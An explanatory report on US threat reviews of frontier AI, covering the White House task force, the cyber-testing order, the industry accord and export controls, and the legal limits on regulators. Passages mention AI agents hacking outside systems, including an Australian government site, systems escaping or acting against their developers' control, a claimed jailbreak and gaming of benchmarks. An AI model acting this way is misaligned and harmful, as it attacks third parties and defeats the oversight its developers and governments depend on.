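# Government-wide threat reviews of frontier AI and their power over narrower regulators

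## What is a threat review, and what does a regulator need in order to act?

A threat review is an assessment of a danger to the country that draws on several government agencies and goes to the head of government, the cabinet or the legislature. As of December 2026, the United States has one under way on artificial intelligence. In early October, President Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline, so its report to the president should arrive around mid-February 2027.

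The agencies that might have to act on that report have much less freedom. Many are narrower regulators, public bodies whose legal powers cover one sector, product or type of harm. Congress grants those powers by statute and sets the agencies' budgets, but it has not yet set budgets for the current fiscal year. A stopgap law holds agencies largely at their 2026 funding levels through December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The White House has asked Congress to extend it to March 31. If Congress agrees, agencies will still be funded at levels set before the task force existed when they receive its findings.

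The task force has not settled whether a broad review can change what a narrower regulator is supposed to do, what it may spend, and whom it may compel. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. One meeting is thin evidence, though, and media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* suggest that the charter includes the question of whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches.

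### Four kinds of review

Threat reviews differ mainly in who asks for them and who reads them.

- The routine intelligence assessment: intelligence agencies write it on a regular schedule for the president and Congress, and nobody has to ask afresh each time.
- The presidential task force: the president puts a question to a group of senior officials, usually with a deadline, and they report back to the president.
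- The outside advisory council or commission: the president or Congress puts the question to people who mostly do not run agencies, and sometimes publishes a version of the answer.
- The technical determination about one product: an official decides whether a particular product crosses a threshold, and the readers are the officials and companies that deal with it.

In an example of the third kind from outside AI, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board studied Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the legal basis for much American surveillance of foreigners abroad. The board concluded that the provision is key to gathering intelligence on threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. The White House released an unclassified version of the study in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026). The board was advising a president about a law that only Congress can amend, and reviewers are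 often in a similar position.

One kind of review can also commission another. Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the AI task force's first acts was to commission a report from an outside council, the president's science advisers. Who requests a review matters because whoever requests it is often expected to act on it. A president who likes a review can quickly sign an order but cannot appropriate money. If a commission reports to Congress, Congress can, at least in principle, change everything a regulator depends on.

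The product determination is a yes or a no instead of a survey of dangers, but it can still draw on several agencies. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the military, consults other security and science officials before designating a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and the designation identifies one as having advanced cyber capabilities. Lawmakers can attach a consequence to a yes much more easily than to a long survey of dangers, however well-informed.

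### Mandate, budget and authority

Before a regulator can do much about a danger, it needs a mandate to address it, money, and some power over the people causing it. In the United States, different bodies control each of these.

| | What it is | Who can change it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The tasks a body has | Congress, the president, or the head of the department | Statute, executive order, or departmental instruction |
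| Budget | The money it may spend | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Appropriation |
| Authority | The power to bind others | Congress, then the agency within the limits Congress set | Statute, then rulemaking |

Mandates are the easiest to change, because Congress isn't the only one that can set them. The president can add tasks by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that cannot override a statute, and the head of a department can add them by memo. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force by memo on October 13, 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the group will organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend enforcement priorities. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation, and again before they seek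 charges. The memo changed who does what inside the department but created no new crimes.

An executive order can move tasks around on a larger scale. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. Six months earlier the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The order also gave new jobs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, even though CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year.

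A regulator also needs money to act. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend public money for a stated purpose and period. Without a new one, an agency that discovers a new danger mostly has to move staff from work on an old one. Congress is supposed to pass twelve regular appropriations bills a year. By Akin's count, the House had passed three of the twelve for fiscal 2027 by late November, and the Senate had passed none. When the bills run late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels while negotiations continue (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

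A continuing resolution can contain exceptions, known as anomalies, which the White House budget office has to request from Congress. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), its latest list includes an extra $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon program and $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense project that is one of the president's priorities. Since the White House has to ask Congress even for the president's priorities, a reviewer who wants a regulator to get new money for forty AI engineers will have to persuade Congress too.

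The president does have some control over how appropriated money reaches agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it in portions called apportionments, and *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (White House, 2025) announced that OMB would adjust the apportionments of independent agencies as well. OMB can slow or steer an agency's spending this way, but it cannot release more than Congress appropriated. The June 2026 order reflects this limit. Trump made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and to fund AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, he told OMB to find out whether any existing grant program had money to spare.

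Authority is the hardest to get. It is the power to bind others by rules, orders, licenses or fines, and it starts when Congress passes a statute giving an agency power over some kind of conduct. The agency then usually fills in the details by rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version, which a court can strike down if the agency has gone beyond its statute. Under an order that dates from the Clinton administration, most executive agencies must also send significant rules to a White House office for review, along with estimates of costs and benefits, as The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) explains. While a mandate can change in an afternoon, new authority requires an act of Congress and often a year or more of rulemaking after that.

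Trump did not try to get around this in his June order. It contains a savings clause, which leaves agencies' legal powers and budget functions unchanged. He also specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or permitting scheme for new AI models.

### What makes an agency independent

An independent agency is one whose heads Congress has tried to protect from removal at will by the president, usually by allowing removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Several members from both parties lead most of these agencies. Some agencies can also go to court without the Justice Department, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *What's Next for Independent Regulatory Agencies?*. The Regulatory Review describes commissions that write rules with the force of law, investigate violations and enforce the rules, all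 outside the ordinary chain of accountability to the president. For decades, independent agencies did not have to send their rules to the White House for review.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite Congress's attempt to protect them. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Federal Reserve is the notable exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection in a separate case the same day. The ruling changed whom the commissioners answer to but not their agencies' statutory powers, which Congress can still expand, shrink or abolish.

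The category of independent agency has never had clear boundaries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* calls that commission an independent agency, as do most people, but its statute does not explicitly protect commissioners from removal, according to K&L Gates' *Quick Guide Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025).

### Regulators and testing bodies

Four federal bodies with the power to compel matter most for what follows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and anticompetitive conduct. It can issue binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue in federal court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications by radio, wire, satellite and cable under a 1934 statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget FY 2025* (2024) also lists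 among the independent agencies, licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unlike the other three, belongs to an ordinary department, Commerce. It runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

These powers are substantial, but there are large gaps between them. If an AI system escaped its developer's control inside an American data center, nobody would have exported anything, no reactor would be involved, and it would not be obvious that anyone had deceived a consumer. A threat review could easily cover that case because it needs no jurisdiction, but a regulator would need jurisdiction to act.

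Testing bodies are not regulators, though people often talk about them as if they were. The main American one is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISSI since the fall of 2026). CAISI evaluates what AI models can do in areas that bear on national security, such as hacking and biology. Horizon explains that it gets access to the leading developers' models through voluntary agreements. CAISI has no power to compel anyone, so it could not fine a developer that declined to cooperate or withhold a license from it.

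CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department, with support from BIS, used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model. CAISI could not have restricted anyone's access to that model, whatever its tests found. Giving CAISI more money or a longer list of models to examine would let it run more tests but would not increase its power over developers.

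### Legal effect and influence

Suppose the AI task force concludes in February that frontier models can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. What happens next depends on whether the finding has legal effect or influence. It has legal effect if it changes somebody's duties or powers by itself, and influence if someone who can change those duties or powers reads it and decides to do so.

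As a rough test, a finding has legal effect if it would give some agency or company a new duty or power even if every reader ignored it. This requires an existing law that attaches that consequence to the finding. The law usually does so through a statutory trigger, a provision under which a finding by one body obliges or empowers another to act. Without a trigger, the biological weapons finding can influence decisions but has no legal effect, however alarming it is and however senior its signatories.

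An official label may impose no legal duty, even if it sounds as though it does. Once the NSA director designates a covered frontier model, the model falls under a framework that allows the government access to it for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. Developers join the framework voluntarily, so the designation creates no additional obligation to the government for a company that stays out.

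Reviewers can still achieve a lot through influence, and experienced ones plan for it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory commission created by Congress, finished its final report in 2021. Its members planned to spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, particularly to get specific proposals into the next annual defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission's endorsement had no legal force, so those proposals would become law only if Congress voted for them.

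The current task force has a more direct link to at least one regulator, because Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the task force. Clayton has said that enforcement against any AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, as reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson could change the FTC's priorities as soon as he read the finished report, but the cases he brought would still have to fit the statutes the FTC already had.

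Sometimes officials bypass the regulators. On December 3 the task force met six technology companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No agency needed new powers to secure this agreement. Trump has called the accord behind it "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding.

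## Who commissions reviews of frontier AI risk, and what do they produce?

Congress commissioned two of the main American reviews of AI risk that came out or were under way in 2026, and the president or people working for him commissioned the rest. Congress can write into law who receives a report it commissions and in what form, whereas the president can decide later who sees a report he commissions.

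| Review | Who asked for it | Who does the work | Who reads it | Due | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Threat Assessment | Congress | Intelligence agencies | Congress, the president | First Monday in February | Yes |
| Cyber tests of frontier models | The president (June 2) | NSA, CISA and the Treasury | Officials and the developer | Framework by August 1 | No |
| Analysis of foreign AI | The president (June 5) | Intelligence agencies | Security officials, some allies | Continuing | Unclear |
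| Task force report | The president (October) | Senior officials | The president, his chief of staff | About February 12, 2027 | Unclear |
| Science council report | The task force | The president's outside advisers | The task force | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pentagon steering committee report | Congress | Defense Department | Congress | January 31, 2027 | Unclear |

### Warnings that assign no tasks

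Every year the director of national intelligence must send Congress an assessment of worldwide threats. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3043b*, requires an unclassified report to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February. The 2026 edition came out about six weeks late, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18.

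US intelligence agencies gave AI much more attention in their 2026 threat report than in earlier years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024, the agencies worried that AI might help rivals develop chemical weapons and help authoritarian governments watch their own citizens. In 2025, they concentrated on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. In 2026, they treated AI as something that affects nearly every other threat. They named China as the most capable competitor and wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars.

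Gabbard also predicted that AI will probably speed up cyber threats, in testimony that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) printed in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Her example was an August 2025 extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. She called it critical that humans stay in control of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests.

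This is about as close as she came to a recommendation on AI, and she did not say who should carry it out. Congress got the assessment it had asked for, but the agencies gave nobody a task. The head of the FTC or the FCC could therefore agree with everything in it about AI and still not know whether any of it was their job.

A president's priorities can also affect a review that Congress requires by law. Gabbard told the senators that the agencies had followed the order of priorities in Trump's National Security Strategy. The foreword, quoted in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), cautions against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation, although intelligence officials had discussed both at the equivalent hearing in 2024. In the meantime, the administration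 had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. That doesn't prove that anyone ordered the subject removed, but someone who read only the 2026 edition would hardly know that the agencies had worried about it.

A more urgent warning followed on June 22 from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that within months, frontier models would be better at hacking than the industry expected. The six officials who signed it, including one from the NSA and one from CISA, told company boards and executives to install security updates faster, isolate systems that don't need to be online, deal with software that no longer gets updates, and rehearse for a breach.

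The signatories conceded that none of this advice was new. It was also not binding, so a hospital that ignored the statement would break no rule unless a regulator had already required the same precautions.

### Testing models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up reviews of one model at a time. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The signed order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process, which the White House text outlines.

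1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.
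4. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

News reports tend to shorten the fourth step to "30 days before release". In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the general public might not get the model until later. A developer could therefore finish the government's part of the process well before the public launch. It could also decline to start that part.

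The government cannot refuse approval at any step, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. It can offer information about the model's capabilities and help in choosing the first users. This may be very useful to a company that wants to prevent its product from being used to attack a power grid.

The process also covers only one kind of danger. The NSA director cannot designate a model under this order because of its knowledge of biology, however worrying that knowledge is. On September 10 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

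The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and on August 4 the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

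Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were. More than a month later the framework was still private, and CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. As of early December, there was no sign that the White House had published the framework.

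Secrecy makes the results hard for a narrower regulator to use. If a developer advertised that its model had passed the government's tests, FTC staff would need two things to check the claim: the results, which may be classified, and the threshold they were measured against, which is classified.

### A memorandum for the agencies that use AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. Its main purpose is to get the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also commissions several pieces of work on risk.

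The director of national intelligence must prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state is to draw up a strategy for working with allies, including by sharing some of the findings. Intelligence and defense officials had until October 3 to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk in national security agencies and submit standard methods for testing the systems those agencies use. A classified annex was due a month earlier. White House officials review the joint strategy and the testing methods before any publication.

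Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials. They include the attorney general and the secretaries of the Treasury and Energy, but not the secretary of commerce or the head of any independent agency. The findings will therefore go mostly to people who buy AI, use it or gather intelligence on other countries' AI. Some of the findings will also be useful to regulators, but someone would have to pass them on.

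The memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end national security contracts with firms that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces depend on. An agency head who can't do without a supplier may grant an exception for up to a year.

A government can attach conditions to its purchases without new regulatory powers, which makes contracts an attractive way to act on a finding quickly. But this works on a company only while it wants the government's business. Such conditions would have little effect on a developer that sells chatbots to teenagers and nothing to the Pentagon.

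### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI's agents had carried out a series of hacks, including one aimed at an Australian government website, and AI had become an issue in the midterm elections. Trump had earlier dismissed predictions of doom as a hoax, but on September 29 he invited technology executives to a lunch that led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it along with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

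Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls in the one-page accord. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The other two layers are outside audits and board oversight. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord is not legally binding and says only that companies "should" do these things. The accord also says that turning the recommendations into law or regulation might make sense later.

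President Biden obtained pledges similar to those in the new accord from many of the same companies in July 2023, as Sanger (2026) recalled in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden-era pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known they would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. The new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to bring in outside experts who can raise the alarm from inside the companies.

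The six companies accepted other deadlines besides the one for hiring auditors when they met the task force on December 3. By December 31, each is to form its internal team and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance, according to CNA.

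According to the White House statement about that meeting, the participants also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An assessment this short is hard for outsiders to check, and a banking regulator deciding whether to hurry banks into new encryption would want to know the evidence behind it.

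### The task force and its charter

Trump announced the task force on October 4 on his own social network. The full text of the post, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), cites no statute or executive order. He had signed two executive orders five days earlier, but one changed the government's term for AI and the other revamped a website for public services. The White House later said he had formally established the group.

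A president does not need a statute to ask senior officials for a report, so the thin legal basis probably won't stop the task force from finishing its work. It matters more afterward, because Trump or his successor can change the group's instructions or dissolve it at any time. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wondered whether it would produce any real protections or just good publicity, Hindustan Times reported.

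Clayton and Ferguson share the leadership with two other vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson is the only one of the four who runs a regulator. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, also take part from outside the administration.

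According to Hindustan Times, the task force will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Its report is supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is due around February 12.

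At its first meeting the group chose to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and what the White House called "model control and accountability". The report it wants from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will evaluate these and other concerns, NDTV reported. Biosecurity and model control and accountability fill obvious gaps in the June testing process, which covers only hacking. "Control" presumably includes the possibility of a system acting against its developer's wishes, the danger that alarmed people over the summer.

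The council may not be a very independent source, though. Trump set it up by executive order to bring together leading figures in science and technology, and made Sacks its co-chair, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Sacks therefore helps to lead the body that will write the report and takes part in the one that ordered it. He has called outside assessments of AI models "pseudoscience", as Eastland noted, and the accord relies heavily on such assessments. Other members of the council may well disagree with him.

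### How the terms of reference shape the answer

Officials who commission a review influence its conclusions by choosing its questions. For example, the first news reports on the White House AI task force's charter, summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gave preventing overregulation as an aim. The members must also consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents "using existing authorities", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relayed Reuters.

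Officials who look for improvements under existing authorities will mostly propose better coordination. At their first meeting, the members already planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the FTC on it. Such a committee could keep two agencies from pursuing the same company while a third waits to be contacted. It could do nothing about harmful conduct that no agency has the power to stop, and the members have been given little encouragement to consider such cases.

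The possible legal duty on AI labs to report security breaches is an important exception, because a general duty would probably need an act of Congress. But the task force has also decided to develop protocols for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If the labs cooperate, members can argue in February that a law is unnecessary, but the case for one becomes much stronger if a lab keeps quiet about something serious before then.

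The timetable also discourages the task force from recommending stricter standards than the companies' own. Its report is meant to cover standards for advanced models, but the six companies will have put their own minimum standards in place twelve days before it is due. The task force could still recommend something stricter, but it would then be telling companies to redo work that the White House had only just asked for.

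The charter also reportedly allows the task force's functions to pass to an agency, which would make the work more permanent. The choice of agency would matter a great deal because the FTC could take companies to court, while ODNI could only write assessments.

Clayton has said he expects ways of governing AI to emerge through dialogue, and has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair. Banks and their supervisors do rely heavily on dialogue, but banks know the Fed can issue orders if the talks go badly. No agency currently has comparable power over AI developers in general.

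### The argument over secrecy

The administration is avoiding stricter rules mainly because of competition with China, which Trump says more regulation would hinder. Clayton has made the same point, saying "The risk of not being first is high." This is an argument against burdening companies, but it doesn't obviously support keeping a voluntary framework secret from the companies that might join it. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

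There is a decent case for classifying the benchmark itself. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen in advance, and a detailed list of what worries the NSA would interest foreign hackers. It is much harder to defend withholding the rest. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked Trump to release the framework on September 9, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology.)

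One objection to the White House's AI review framework is that it favors the largest AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed the framework. The largest labs know what the government wants to see and can prepare for it, while a start-up with a very capable model would have to find out as it went along. This seems at odds with the administration's concern about holding back innovation.

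Five Democratic senators had already complained in August about the Trump administration's "opaque" standards, after what they considered erratic treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked how the administration decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving companies and their customers more reason to build and use trusted American models.

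Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, has a broader objection. He told the Associated Press that by putting Clayton and Michael in charge, the administration was presenting AI model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights (Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Ferguson's role and the planned consumer protection committee weaken this objection somewhat. Still, a consumer regulator generally has to justify its rules in public and defend them in court, which is hard to do with evidence that only people with security clearances may read.

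Congress will also get information that doesn't depend on what Trump chooses to share. The defense law it passed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must analyze the technology's risks and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The next Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified account of the threats facing the country, is due to Congress a day later. Clayton, as director of national intelligence, will be responsible for both that assessment and the report on AI due to Trump less than two weeks later.

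## Can a review change what a regulator may legally do?

A threat review can persuade officials that a danger is worse than they thought, and the president can order them to treat it as urgent, but neither the review nor the order adds to the powers Congress has given an agency. Both can still matter a great deal, because many regulatory statutes are old and broadly worded, and worried officials can often find a provision to use.

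### The cases that set the limits

The leading case on presidential orders is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The Court found that no statute authorized this, expressly or by implication, and struck the order down. In a passage reproduced in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The ruling did not depend on whether Truman was right about the danger of a steel shortage.

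Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) more than any other part of the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. A president who claims a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant, as it did with seizures in 1947, is in a weak legal position.

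Agencies face a similar limit when they claim very large powers under a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Obama-era climate rule for which the Environmental Protection Agency had read a short provision of the Clean Air Act as allowing it to push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. The Court held, six to three, that a decision of such economic and political importance needs clear authorization from Congress, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. The doctrine would be a serious obstacle for the FCC if it claimed, for example, that its 1934 communications statute allowed it to license every frontier model.

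Declaring an emergency may not expand what a regulator can legally do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not let President Trump impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). One of them, Chief Justice John Roberts, rejected the argument that emergency powers fall outside the doctrine and suggested that courts should be skeptical of alleged emergencies that cut into Congress's powers (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). The views of three justices don't bind lower courts, but a president who declared an AI emergency would be wise to find a statute that plainly covers it.

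For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Judges still give weight to an agency's knowledge of the facts, and Congress can still leave a judgment to an agency, such as whether a risk is "unacceptable". A well-supported finding from a threat review may therefore settle a dispute over how dangerous a model is, but it is almost irrelevant to whether an export law covers a chatbot.

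### A close reading of the June order

The savings clause in section 5 of Trump's June 2 order keeps the order within these limits. Under the clause, nothing in the order may "impair or otherwise affect" agencies' legal authority. Presidents include this wording in most executive orders. It prevents agencies from claiming new powers under the order and preserves the powers they already have, so the order did not change BIS's power over exports.

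Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, so officials can't cite section 3 as authority to require a license. They can still require one if a statute lets them, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required one for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic would have had little basis to sue over section 3(c), because section 5 provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

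The wording also explains why a threat finding under the order creates no duty for developers, because section 3 describes only what they "would be able to" do. Stronger wording from Trump would not have been enough to impose fines, since a fine requires a statute and the section on frontier models cites none.

The president was much firmer with his own officials. He gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue binding operational directives on defending civilian federal networks. A 2014 statute requires civilian agencies to comply with these directives. A finding about AI hacking can therefore change within weeks how the Agriculture Department patches its servers, without changing how the model's developer operates.

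### How a finding gets into law

A review's finding has legal effect only if a statute gives it one or an agency with relevant power uses it. Officials can use a finding in four main ways, and judges are much stricter about some than others.

The slowest way to use a review's finding is to cite it as evidence for a new rule. Judges then ask whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and reasonably explained its choice. This standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials had not explained why they didn't simply require airbags. A threat review could be excellent evidence, but a classified one is hard to use because agencies generally have to disclose the technical data behind a proposed rule so that the public can comment.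 An unclassified test that outsiders can repeat would often be more useful to a regulator than a far more alarming classified finding.

An agency may issue an emergency or interim rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It usually has to show good cause for the hurry. A review that describes an imminent danger helps show good cause, but it doesn't give the agency power to make a rule that its statute doesn't authorize. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled differently on two vaccine requirements, although Covid was equally dangerous in both cases. It blocked an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, because the workplace safety statute did not extend to a general public health measure. It allowed an interim rule requiring vaccination for staff at health facilities that take federal money, because Congress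 had let the health secretary set conditions to protect their patients. It also accepted the secretary's reasons for skipping the usual comment period.

Enforcement priorities are the easiest to change. In section 4 of the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Judges rarely interfere with such choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to bring a case. But when prosecutors do bring one, they have to prove that the defendant broke an existing law. Hacking laws generally require intent, so they suit a criminal who uses an AI agent much better than a developer whose agent broke into a computer by itself.

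Finally, officials can decide that an old statute covers more than they used to think, as BIS tried to do twice in 2026. This is tempting when a danger is new and Congress is slow to act, but it has been risky since *Loper Bright*.

### Export controls on two AI models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

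An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

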